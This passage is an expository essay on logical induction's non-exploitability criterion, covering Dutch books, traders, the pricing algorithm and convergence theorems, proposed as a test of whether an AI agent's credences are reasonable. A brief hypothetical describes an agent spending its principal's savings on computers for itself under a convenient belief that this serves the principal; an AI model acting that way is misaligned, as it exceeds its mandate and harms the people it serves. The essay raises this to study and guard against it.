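# Logical induction's non-exploitability criterion as a standard for reasonable AI credences

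## Why "trying" needs a standard for beliefs

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited time to think can assign sensible probabilities to claims of logic and mathematics before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit. The theory treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Its one requirement, the logical induction criterion, is roughly that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profit at those prices while risking only a limited amount. This may help us decide when an AI agent that acts on its own expectations, and is sometimes wrong, counts as honestly trying to serve the people it works for.

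The question comes from a definition that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in April 2018. He called an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Other researchers had used "alignment" for the much larger problem of making AI turn out well, and Christiano later settled on "intent alignment" for the narrower notion. H is usually called the principal, meaning the person or group that the agent ought to serve.

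Christiano gives the example of an assistant that goes to the store to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, when H really prefers oranges. He counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what H wants and was only wrong about what that was. An aligned assistant may also misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a bad side effect. Better knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one, since the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. The definition has critics, but its appeal is that it separates the problem of giving an AI system the right goal from the problem of making the system competent.

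Christiano also called the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. Decision theory already has a way to make it more precise.

### Trying as choosing by expectation

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, in this case for the principal. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by the agent's credence that things stand that way:

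EU(a) = Σ c(s) × U(a, s)

Here a is an action, s runs over the ways the world might be, c(s) is the agent's credence in s, and U(a, s) is how well the principal fares if the agent does a and the world is s. The natural formal reading is that an agent is trying to do what its principal wants when it picks the action with the highest expected utility (EU). Christiano gives no such formula, so this reading is a reconstruction, but the idea of weighing outcomes by belief is old. In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey held that people uncertain of the facts choose the option with the greatest expected value. In his example, which *The Next Swan* retells, how far a traveller at a crossroads will go out of the way to check the route depends on how confident the traveller already is.

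To apply the formula to the shopping trip, suppose the principal's preferred fruit has utility 10 and the other fruit 2, and the assistant has credence 0.8 that the principal prefers apples. Buying apples then has expected utility 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, and buying oranges 3.6. Asking first guarantees the right fruit but annoys the principal slightly. If the annoyance lowers utility by 1, asking has expected utility 9, so the assistant should ask. With credence 0.95 in apples, buying them without asking has expected utility 9.6, so the assistant should not ask. Christiano likewise says that an aligned assistant decides whether to ask by weighing how much the choice matters, how sure it is, and how annoying the question would be.

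### Convenient beliefs

The formula doesn't restrict the agent's credences. Suppose an agent spends its principal's savings on extra computers for itself, and has a credence of 0.99 that this is what the principal most wants. The agent expects its action to serve the principal very well, so it passes the test, just as the buyer of apples did.

Evidence may not correct such beliefs, even in an agent that learns from experience. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved a theorem to this effect in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. It concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with a prior, a set of credences that gives every computable environment a value above zero. It updates on what it observes and always takes the action with the highest expected reward, where each reward lies between 0 and 1 and later rewards count for less. For any computable policy,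 meaning any rule for choosing actions that a program could follow, Leike and Hutter construct a prior under which following that policy is AIXI's only optimal choice. This holds for as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above a threshold ε, which can be as small as one likes.

Leike and Hutter build what they call the dogmatic prior by combining an ordinary mixture of all the environments with one punishing environment. The punishing environment behaves like the mixture while the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. With ε at 0.01, the agent has a credence of about 99 percent in the punishing environment. No experience shifts that credence while the agent follows the policy, because both components predict the same observations. Departing can be worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099, since only the mixture, with the remaining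 1 percent of the credence, could still give reward. Following the policy is worth more than the threshold of 0.01, so the agent follows it. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the threshold is unnecessary, and every policy is uniquely optimal under some prior.

Leike and Hutter were writing about optimality, not alignment, but if "reward" is read as the principal's satisfaction, their theorem describes an agent that could do almost anything and still be choosing what it believes serves the principal best. Its belief may be false, but the agent never finds out because it expects testing it to be ruinous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the result and mentions adding exploration as a remedy. In Thompson sampling, for instance, the agent draws a hypothesis at random in proportion to its credences and acts on it for a while. That should help a learner escape a bad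 start, but it leaves open whether the starting beliefs were reasonable, and the agent will sometimes do what it expects to be worse for its principal.

So the formal reading needs a further condition. In honest trying, an agent chooses what it expects to serve its principal best, and its expectations are reasonable. An agent should pass the test of reasonableness if it is wrong only because of what it could not have known or worked out, but fail if its beliefs are merely convenient. Requiring true beliefs would be too strict, since the buyer of apples would fail.

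### What probability theory asks

Probability theory is the obvious source for such a standard. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives its rules for credences: credence 1 in every logical truth, credence 0 in every logical falsehood, and a credence in "A or B" equal to the credence in A plus the credence in B, minus the credence in both together. The dogmatic prior satisfies these rules (apart from a technicality about whether the weights add up to 1), so they don't rule it out. On logical questions, the rules are also too strict for any limited agent to satisfy.

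Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because any true statement of arithmetic follows from any other. By the laws of probability, a claim can't be less probable than something that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and the credence in the claim must be 0. A perfect Bayesian therefore can't give a credence of about 0.1, which is what most people would give before doing the calculation. A computer can find this digit quickly, but the same rules apply to a digit so remote that no computer will ever reach it, or to the output of a program that would need a thousand years to finish.

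This problem arises only with uncertainty about the logical consequences of what one already knows. Suppose a computer's output depends on a coin toss that nobody has seen. Thinking harder will not reveal how the coin fell. One has to look, and can then use Bayes' theorem to revise one's credences. If the computer is instead working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, one can find the answer by thinking, but Bayes' theorem cannot guide the revision because the probability rules require a reasoner to be certain of the answer from the start. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Reasoners ordinarily fail to meet it because they have not worked out all the logical consequences of what they know, a condition called logical non-omniscience.

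Pettigrew's example of a reasoner who is blameless despite not being omniscient is a first-year logic student who has just learned truth tables and has to work out whether Peirce's law, "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p", is a logical truth. It is, but the student is surely not irrational to be unsure at first and to grow more confident as each row of the table comes out true.

An AI agent is usually in the student's position. It may have to choose between two plans for its principal when the better choice depends on the result of a simulation it has no time to run. If being reasonable meant obeying the probability rules in full, every such agent would be unreasonable, and we could no longer use the test to distinguish honest agents from self-serving ones.

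### The bookie who knows one more theorem

The rule about logical truths is hard to drop on its own, because the best-known argument for the rules, the Dutch book argument of Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, supports all of them or none. The argument treats a credence as a price. If you are 70 percent confident of rain tomorrow, in Pettigrew's example, your credence commits you to paying any amount below 7 dollars for a ticket worth 10 dollars if it rains and nothing otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at your own prices, that together lose you money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the simplest case, in which someone has credence 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. A bookie sells this person a one-dollar ticket on each, for 1.02 dollars in all. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the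 buyer gets back one dollar and loses two cents.

Ramsey made the point only in passing, and Vineberg (2016), in *Dutch Book Arguments*, reports considerable debate over what it was supposed to establish. De Finetti turned it into a theorem. Each possible world can be written as a row of numbers, with 1 for each claim that is true there and 0 for each that is false. Credences are safe from a Dutch book over a set of worlds exactly when they are a weighted average of those worlds' rows. For a claim and its negation, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every weighted average of them sums to 1, so the credences (0.51, 0.51) are exposed to a Dutch book. If the set contains all the logically possible worlds and no others, the safe credences are exactly those that obey the probability rules.

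That last condition requires logical omniscience. The digits of π are the same in every logically possible world, so every average of the rows gives "the 87,653rd digit is a 7" a credence of exactly 0 or exactly 1. A bookie who has calculated the digit can exploit a reasoner with credence 0.1 that it is a 7 and 0.9 that it is not. If the digit is not a 7, the bookie sells the reasoner a one-dollar ticket on "it is a 7" for 9 cents. If it is a 7, the bookie sells a one-dollar ticket on "it is not" for 89 cents. In both cases the ticket is worthless in every logically possible world, and the bookie can raise the stakes at will.

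The philosopher Eells stressed in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) that the bookie needs only logical and mathematical skill for this, not extra knowledge of matters of fact. Following Eells, Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that one logical fact known to the bookie but not to the reasoner is enough for a Dutch book, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. This greatly weakens the argument. It seems fair to call paying 1.02 dollars for a dollar irrational, because the buyer could have noticed the mistake with a moment's arithmetic. The reasoner who lost 9 cents on π had no such way to see the loss coming, and lost to someone with more computing time.

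### Early attempts at a weaker test

The statistician I. J. Good saw the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking went further and changed the betting test itself. He replaced logical possibility with personal possibility, which covers anything the person does not know to be false. He used "know" in a strict sense, in which someone can know p and know that p implies q, yet not know q because they have never put the two together. The only bookies who count under this test are those who know no more than the person they bet against, about logic as well as facts.

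Pettigrew, who develops Hacking's idea, shows how much this permits. Suppose you have credences in three sentences A, B and C, where C is "A or B", but you have not yet noticed this. All eight combinations of true and false are personally possible for you, and any credences are allowed, even a lower credence in C than in A. The ordinary rules return gradually as you learn logic. Once you notice what C means, you can rule out four of the eight combinations, and your credence in C must be at least as high as your credence in A and in B, and no higher than their sum. If you then learn that A and B exclude each other, your credence in C must equal that sum.

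Eells thought Hacking's test far too permissive. If a bookie may know no more than you do, no bookie who counts can exploit an inconsistency you haven't noticed, so the test "requires only that you not know that you're not coherent". This would again allow an AI agent to hold convenient beliefs, as long as it never put together the premises that count against them. Pettigrew tries to address this problem with a separate account of when logical ignorance deserves criticism, which draws on Good's theorem about the value of gathering information.

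Eells also objected to Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal, which in effect demands omniscience about one part of logic, such as the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and excuses ignorance of the rest. Some truths in that part are too long for anyone to recognise, while "for all x, if x is F then x is F" falls outside it and is obvious to anyone. Eells argued that the line between the logical facts a rational agent must see and those it may overlook should depend on how complex they are. Rationality might even come in degrees, according to where the line falls for a given agent.

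Eells did not try to define the measure of complexity that this would require. Computer science has related measures, which count the steps a computation needs. Garrabrant and colleagues used such a measure in the betting test to limit the bookie by the computation it takes to find the winning bets, regardless of what the agent has noticed.

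## The criterion and how a reasoner can meet it

A Dutch book is a single set of bets, whereas the test that Garrabrant and colleagues designed involves betting over an unlimited number of days. The reasoner posts new prices every day as proofs slowly come in, and it can lose some money while it learns and still pass.

### Prices, proofs and worlds

The reasoner has credences in sentences of a formal language that can express claims about numbers and computer programs. A market is a sequence of daily price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, …, each of which gives every sentence a price from 0 to 1. The sequence must be computable, meaning that one program can calculate the price of any sentence on any day. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.75, then on day n the reasoner has credence 0.75 in φ and is willing to buy or sell, for 75 cents, a share that is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false.

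Daily lists separate what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a long sentence of the form "1 + 1 + … + 1 is even", which anyone can settle, but only by counting the ones. They suggest picturing a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. The reasoner fills in one column a day, and a later column may correct an earlier one.

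The proofs come from a deductive process, a computable procedure that releases more proved sentences each day. Dₙ is the set of sentences it has released by day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A theorem whose shortest proof is a million characters long therefore appears on day one million, although the reasoner may give it a high price long before then.

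A share also needs a value before anyone has proved or refuted its sentence, and the theory uses worlds to define that value. A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is consistent with Dₙ, or plausible on day n, if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly, so that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B both are. It need not make mathematical sense in any other way. In some worlds that are plausible on day 1, the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 7 and an 8, because the rules for "and", "or" and "not" don't connect the sentence "the digit is 7" with the sentence "the digit is 8". Once the deductive process releases a theorem that rules out such a world, that world is permanently excluded.

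A reasoner must be omniscient to pass de Finetti's test when the worlds are the logically possible ones. The set of plausible worlds is much larger and shrinks as more is proved, and the reasoner doesn't have to know which worlds are in it. Peirce's law, the formula that puzzled the logic student, is true in every plausible world from day 1 because it follows from the rules for the connectives alone. A market may still price it at 60 cents for a while, as long as no efficiently computable trader can profit from such mistakes forever. Eells's complaint about Garber, that some truths of this kind are too long for anyone to recognise, therefore has less force here.

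### Trades and traders

Suppose that φ costs 40 cents on day 7 and ψ costs 30 cents, and that someone buys 3 shares of φ and sells 2 shares of ψ. The purchase costs 1.20 dollars and the sale brings in 60 cents, which leaves the buyer 60 cents out of pocket. Garrabrant and colleagues write the whole trade as

−0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ

The first number is the cash term, which records the money paid or received. The trade's value in a world comes from replacing each sentence that is true there with 1 and each that is false with 0. The trade is worth 2.40 dollars if φ is true and ψ false, and it loses 2.60 dollars if φ is false and ψ true. Replacing each sentence with its price that day gives −0.6 + 1.2 − 0.6 = 0. The cash term makes every trade worth zero at the day's prices, so by the reasoner's own credences no trade favors either side.

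A trading strategy for day n is a trade of this form in which the numbers of shares may depend on prices:

T = c + ξ₁φ₁ + … + ξₖφₖ, where c = −(ξ₁Pₙ(φ₁) + … + ξₖPₙ(φₖ))

Each ξ is a number of shares, negative for a sale, and must be a continuous function of the prices up to and including day n. A strategy may build these functions from prices and fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing by a number that is at least 1. For example, without any information about what φ means, a strategy can compare the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buy the cheaper one and sell the other in proportion to the gap. If φ costs 10 cents less, the strategy buys a tenth of a share of φ and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ". The two sentences are true in the same plausible worlds, so the trade earns one cent in all of them.

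A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program can write out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, meaning the number of steps never exceeds some fixed formula such as n² or 5n³ + 10. This limit applies only to writing the strategy, not to settling the sentences it mentions, so a trader can bet on the output of a program that would take a thousand years to finish.

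### What counts as exploiting a market

After n days a trader holds the sum of its trades, T₁ + … + Tₙ. These holdings have a value, W(T₁ + … + Tₙ), in each world W that is plausible on day n, meaning consistent with Dₙ. The trader exploits the market if the set of these values, over all days and all plausible worlds, is bounded below but not above. In other words, its plausible losses never exceed some fixed amount, while its plausible gains have no limit.

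Garrabrant and colleagues begin with a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day forever, and a trader that buys one share a day. Suppose the deductive process releases the sentence on day 100. By day 99 the trader has spent 49.50 dollars, all of which it would lose in a plausible world where the sentence is false. From day 100 the sentence is true in every plausible world, so each 50-cent share is worth a dollar. The trader is then 50 dollars ahead on day 100 and 500 dollars ahead on day 1,000. It exploits the market because its plausible losses never exceed 49.50 dollars, while its plausible gains grow without limit.

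In their other example, Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ on its own. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all, and so holds −5 + 10φ + 10ψ. At first there are plausible worlds in which both sentences are false and the trader has lost its 5 dollars. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world. The holdings are then worth at least 10 − 5 = 5 dollars, and 15 dollars in worlds where both are true. If the prices stay the same and the trader repeats the purchase every day, it exploits the market even though its shares never pay out. The reasoner's mistake was in the sum of the two prices, which was 50 cents when it should have been at least a dollar.

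The limit on losses matters as much as the absence of a limit on gains. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares when the price of a sentence is low and sells them when it is high, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. It makes money every round, but it puts more at risk each time, and the plausible value of its holdings has no lower bound, so this doesn't count as exploitation. If it did, a gambler with unlimited credit would seem to show that the prices were bad by doubling the stake after every loss.

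Exploitation also differs from a Dutch book in that the profit need not be certain. An exploiting trader may have unlimited gains in some plausible worlds and none in others. This makes exploitation easier to achieve, so in this respect the criterion is more demanding than a ban on sure losses.

A market meets the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process D if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to D. Such a market is called a logical inductor over D. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, an invitation to mathematicians to work in the field, states the condition similarly and gives an example. Suppose an AI agent must deal with an unfamiliar program and wants to know whether that program will cooperate. The agent might have no proof either way when it has to act, but it could treat "the other program cooperates" as a sentence with a price, and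 revise the price while it looks for a proof.

### Why the traders get polynomial time

The time limit protects a reasoner from the bookie who has calculated one more digit of π. A program can calculate the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so an efficiently computable trader can know that digit by day n, and a reasoner who keeps getting such digits wrong can be exploited. But no known method finds the digit in position 2ⁿ in time polynomial in n. By day 50, that position is past one quadrillion. As far as anyone knows, a reasoner can keep giving a credence of 0.1 to "the digit in position 2ⁿ is a 7" on day n, and no efficiently computable trader can exploit it.

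If traders faced a stricter limit, such as a multiple of n² steps, a reasoner could go on missing patterns that take n³ steps to find and still meet the criterion. It could also use less computation. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the result as "dumber" inductors with better running times. Under a looser limit that allowed exponential time, traders could calculate the digit in position 2ⁿ on day n, and the reasoner would have to learn those digits too.

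The choice of polynomial time is mostly a convenience. Running one polynomial-time procedure after another, or feeding the output of one into the next, still takes polynomial time, which simplifies the proofs. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter presentation of the theory, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say that this notion of efficiency "is not crucial to the definition".

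A theorem in the online post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* makes the choice look even less important. If no polynomial-time trader can exploit a market, then its prices on days 2^(2ⁿ) (4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on) form a market that no exponential-time trader can exploit, relative to the deductive process sampled on the same days. This works because the sampled days are so far apart. A trader that needs 2²⁵ steps for its fifth strategy, about 34 million, is well within a polynomial limit by the fifth sampled day, which is day 4,294,967,296. If an exponential-time trader could exploit the sampled market, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original by copying it on the sampled days and doing nothing in between. A logical inductor therefore does eventually catch up with stronger traders, but only after an enormous delay. Which traders an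 AI agent should have to withstand is a separate question that depends on what the agent can compute in the time it has.

### An algorithm that meets the criterion

The main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that for every deductive process, there is a computable market that meets the criterion. They prove it by giving an algorithm that calculates the prices. The algorithm combines the infinitely many traders into one, then sets each day's prices so that this trader gains almost nothing.

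The algorithm first needs a list of all efficiently computable traders. No general method can tell from a program's code whether it always finishes in polynomial time, so each entry on the list pairs a program with a polynomial. On day n, the algorithm runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has output a valid trading strategy by then, the pair follows it, and otherwise it makes no trade. Every pair is therefore an efficiently computable trader, and the list includes all such traders.

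Many of these traders would lose money without limit. If the traders shared an account, these losses could cancel out another trader's winnings, so the algorithm caps each trader's losses. It makes a copy of each trader with a loss limit of 1 dollar, another with a limit of 2 dollars, and so on. A copy trades as the original does until an order could take its losses past the limit in some plausible world, and the algorithm then scales that order down to fit. Suppose a copy with a limit of 5 dollars is already down 3 dollars in one plausible world, and today's order could lose another 4 dollars there. Only 2 dollars remain, so the algorithm halves the order. Once the original trader's losses reach the limit in some plausible world, the copy stops trading permanently from the next day.

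A trader that exploits the market never has a net loss greater than some fixed amount. If a copy of that trader has a loss limit above that amount, the algorithm never has to interfere with its trades, so the copy exploits the market too.

Next, the algorithm combines all the copies into one large trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the trading firm. Trader number k joins on day k, so the firm deals with only finitely many traders on any given day. Each trader has infinitely many copies, one for each loss limit, but on any given day all the copies with high enough limits make the same trade, so the algorithm can add them up in one step. The copy of trader k with loss limit b gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b), so the firm's losses can never exceed the sum of b/2^(k+b) over all k and b, which is 2 dollars.

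Every weight is above zero, however small, so the firm's share of an unlimited gain is also unlimited. Suppose the third trader on the list exploits the market and never loses as much as 4 dollars. The copy with a 4-dollar loss limit has a weight of 1/2⁷, or 1/128. Once its holdings are worth 13,056 dollars in some plausible world, the firm's share is 102 dollars. The other copies can lose the firm at most 2 dollars in total, so the firm is at least 100 dollars ahead in that world. So if any efficiently computable trader exploits the market, the firm does too.

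The algorithm must then keep the firm from exploiting the market. On each day n, it works out the firm's strategy, which specifies how much the firm would buy or sell at any prices. It then searches for prices at which the resulting trade gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in every world, and posts them. The firm gains at most 50 cents on day 1, at most 25 cents on day 2, and at most one dollar in total. It therefore doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficiently computable trader.

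### Why suitable prices always exist

The last step requires that such prices exist, and continuity guarantees that they do. A toy case has one sentence and two traders. At price p, trader A wants to buy 2(0.7 − p) shares and trader B wants to buy 0.4 − p shares, where a negative number is a sale. A buys whenever the price is below 70 cents, B buys whenever it is below 40 cents, and A responds twice as strongly to price changes.

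| Price | A's demand | B's demand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Total demand is 1.8 − 3p, which is zero at p = 0.6. At that price A buys a fifth of a share and B sells a fifth. If the sentence is true, A gains 8 cents and B loses 8. If it is false, A loses 12 cents and B gains 12. The two are in effect betting against each other, and together they win nothing from the reasoner. The price of 60 cents is a weighted average of 70 and 40 cents, the prices at which A and B would stop trading, with A's price counted twice.

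There may be no price at which demand is zero. The trader that buys one share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day buys it at any price. If it were the only trader, the algorithm would push the price towards one dollar, since nobody can profit from a share that costs as much as it can ever pay. The trader may gain no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar from its purchase on day 10, so the price that day must be above 99.9 cents. The price gets this high even if the proof is still far off, because the algorithm responds to the trader's demand. In the full market, other traders might push the price down.

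With a single sentence, a demand that varies continuously with price is either zero at some price, positive at every price or negative at every price, because it can't change sign without passing through zero. In the first case the price at which demand is zero will do, in the second a price of one dollar will, and in the third a price of zero will. The paper *Defensive forecasting* used this argument in 2005 for a game in which a forecaster gives probabilities for a series of yes-or-no events. In each round a sceptic announces a continuous rule for betting at any probability the forecaster might choose. The forecaster can always choose a probability at which the sceptic's capital doesn't grow, however the event turns out.

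Pricing several sentences at once is harder, because demand for one may depend on the price of another. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous rule for moving points within a solid cube of any finite dimension leaves at least one point where it was. Each dimension is the price of one sentence the firm trades that day, and the rule adds to each price the number of shares demanded, stopping at 0 or 1. In the toy case, the rule moves a price of 0.5 up to 0.8 and a price of 0.7 down to 0.4, but leaves 0.6 unchanged. If the rule leaves every price unchanged, then for each sentence the firm either doesn't trade, buys at one dollar, or sells at zero, and it can't gain from such a trade in any world.

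Brouwer's theorem guarantees that these prices exist but doesn't provide a way to find them, and they may not be fractions. The algorithm therefore tries lists of fractions one after another. Because the firm's demand is continuous, any list close enough to the right one lets the firm gain only a tiny amount, so the search is sure to end.

Without continuity, the search could go on forever. Consider a trader that buys one share of a sentence if the price is below 50 cents and otherwise sells one. If it buys at 49 cents, it gains 51 cents if the sentence is true. If it sells at 50 cents, it gains 50 cents if the sentence is false. At every price there is some world in which it gains at least half a dollar. This is a real danger with sentences that refer to their own price. A continuous version of the trader might buy one share below 49 cents, sell one above 51 cents, and shift smoothly from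 buying to selling in between, making no trade at 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity requirement as a limit on precision, since a continuous strategy can't respond to arbitrarily small differences in price.

Very little of this construction depends on logic. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) adapts it to forecasting random observations, replacing the market with a forecaster and the traders with gamblers. It proves that for any countable collection of gamblers (one that could be put in a numbered list), there is a forecaster against which no gambler in the collection can make an infinite profit on a finite budget.

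### The cost in computation

The algorithm is far too slow to use. Suppose the firm trades 20 sentences one day. To check one list of prices, the algorithm must value the firm's trade under each of the more than one million ways of making those sentences true or false. Even if it considered only prices in whole cents, it would have about 10⁴⁰ lists to choose from. The firm soon trades far more than 20 sentences, because it takes on another trader every day.

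Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for their algorithm's running time, which depends on details they leave open, such as the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractions. They aimed for clear proofs rather than speed, and they call the running time "abysmal" and say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. They compare their algorithm to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction from the 1960s that no computer can carry out but that has still guided the design of practical methods. For logical inductors in general, they expect a trade-off between how long each day's prices take to calculate and how many days the prices take to settle down, but they leave its size as an open problem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, lists the missing estimates among the theory's main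 gaps. The theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited resources can do, and it gives no usable figure for how much computation a particular task requires.

Some of the running time is unavoidable. The algorithm has to run traders with time limits of n², n³, n¹⁰⁰ and so on, so no polynomial bounds its own running time. Any other algorithm that meets the criterion would also need more than polynomial time, at least if its deductive process covers arithmetic. This follows from the definitions. Suppose an efficiently computable trader could calculate the day's prices before placing its order. For each day n, one can write a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. The trader calculates this price, buys one share if it is below 50 cents, and sells one share if it isn't. Either way it gains at least 50 cents once the deductive process settles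 the sentence. If it waits for each bet to be settled before placing the next, it never risks more than 50 cents, and it exploits the market.

The continuity requirement doesn't stop a trader from exploiting prices it can calculate in advance, because its order can then be just "buy one" or "sell one", with no formula that depends on the price. The reasoner is protected only if its prices are too hard for the trader to calculate. A reasoner that meets the criterion must therefore use more computation than any of the traders it withstands.

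No AI agent can be safe from every trader with as much computing power as itself, so a fair test has to use traders with less. The criterion does this, unlike the example in which a bookie with more computing power than the reasoner exploited the reasoner's credence about π.

### One deductive process or all of them

The criterion is relative to a deductive process, so a market can meet it for one process and fail it for another. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a deductive process could release facts about the images from a webcam instead of mathematical facts. Suppose a lamp is on in every image, and someone runs the algorithm on this process and saves the prices. A program that replays the saved prices also meets the criterion relative to this process, because the prices are the same. But the replayed prices do not depend on new images. If someone points the camera at a lamp that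 is always off, the replay will still come to price "the lamp is on in image n" at close to a dollar on day n. A trader that sells one such share at a time will gain nearly a dollar on every sale, and so exploit the market.

The algorithm itself doesn't have this weakness. Its prices on day n depend only on what the deductive process has released by then, and the existence theorem holds for every deductive process, so the same algorithm meets the criterion whichever process it is given. One might call this meeting the universal version of the criterion.

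Abram Demski, whose earlier framework for assigning probabilities to sentences is used in the 2016 paper, argues that only the universal version is of real interest and that the paper was wrong to make the single-process version central. If a method has to succeed with only one process, a designer who knows what that process will release can build in the answers, so the method doesn't have to learn them. Demski has also described a weaker criterion, in unpublished work that he credits mostly to Sam Eisenstat. Prices that never change can meet this criterion but not the original. As Demski recalls the result, the two criteria coincide when a method has to work for every deductive process. If that is right, the exact wording of the criterion matters less for the universal version than for the single-process one.

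Demski's point also applies to whether an AI agent's expectations are reasonable. The agent's designers can't know everything it will observe or prove, so it needs a way of forming credences that would also have worked if the evidence had come out differently. A record of the prices it actually posted can't show that it has one, since a replay could have produced the same record. Showing this would require examining how the agent forms its credences, or testing it on evidence its designers did not foresee.

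## Convergence and learning ahead of proof

Reasoners that meet the criterion share many good properties. Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of these by supposing that a market lacks the property and then describing an efficiently computable trader that would exploit it, which the criterion rules out. The theorems in this section apply to every logical inductor, not just the one their algorithm produces. They hold when the reasoner's theory, such as Peano arithmetic, is consistent and the deductive process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that are inconsistent with the theory.

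### Prices settle down

By the Convergence theorem, the price of any sentence φ approaches a limit, written P∞(φ). If it didn't, then for some p and ε, the price would be below p − ε on infinitely many days and above p + ε on infinitely many others. A trader could buy a share whenever the price was below p − ε, hold it until the price rose above p + ε, and sell it for a gain of at least 2ε. With p at 0.5 and ε at 0.1, the trader would buy for less than 40 cents, sell for more than 60, and make at least 20 cents on each share.

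As described, this trader breaks the continuity rule because it switches abruptly between buying and doing nothing. In the full proof, it starts buying small fractions of a share once the price drops below p − ε/2 and completes the purchase only at p − ε. It sells in the same gradual way. It therefore makes some trades at less favorable prices, so the guaranteed gain falls to ε per swing. It never holds more than one share, so its losses can't exceed p dollars, or 50 cents in the example.

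A reasonable believer may change its credence in a sentence many times, but the credence can't keep swinging by at least some fixed amount forever. This holds even for sentences that the theory never proves or refutes.

### The limit obeys the probability rules

By the Limit Coherence theorem, the limiting prices form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the theory. The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that three conditions are enough for this, if they hold for all sentences φ and ψ:

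- If the theory proves φ, then P∞(φ) = 1.
- If the theory refutes φ, then P∞(φ) = 0.
- If the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

If the first condition failed, the price of some theorem might settle at 90 cents. A trader could wait until the theorem was true in every plausible world, then buy one share a day. Each share would immediately be worth a dollar, so the trader would gain about 10 cents a day. If a refuted sentence kept a price of 10 cents, a trader could sell a share of it every day.

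For the third condition, suppose "φ or ψ" settles at 70 cents, and φ and ψ at 30 cents each. A trader sells one share of "φ or ψ" for 70 cents and buys one share each of φ and ψ, which together cost 60 cents. Once no plausible world makes both φ and ψ true, the two shares it bought pay exactly what it owes on the share it sold. The trader keeps the 10-cent difference and can repeat the trade every day. If "φ or ψ" settled below 60 cents instead, the trader would buy it and sell φ and ψ.

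These traders have to start late enough that the prices have nearly settled, but they don't have to detect when that happens, because the starting day can be a fixed number in the trader's program. There is one such trader for every possible starting day, and the proof needs only one that starts late enough.

The limit therefore obeys all the rules of probability, including the rule that every theorem gets credence 1, although no reasoner with finite resources reaches it. If the theory includes arithmetic, no program can compute the limit. One could turn such a program into a consistent method for deciding every sentence of arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

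Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that this is a general difficulty for theories that assign probabilities to sentences. Several natural proposals, applied to a language that includes arithmetic, lead to probabilities that can't be defined in arithmetic and so can't be computed. The most natural way to weaken the requirements gives probabilities that can be defined in arithmetic but still can't be computed. Logical induction computes prices each day that are not fully coherent, and these converge to a coherent limit that no program can compute.

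### Why coherence in the limit is cheap

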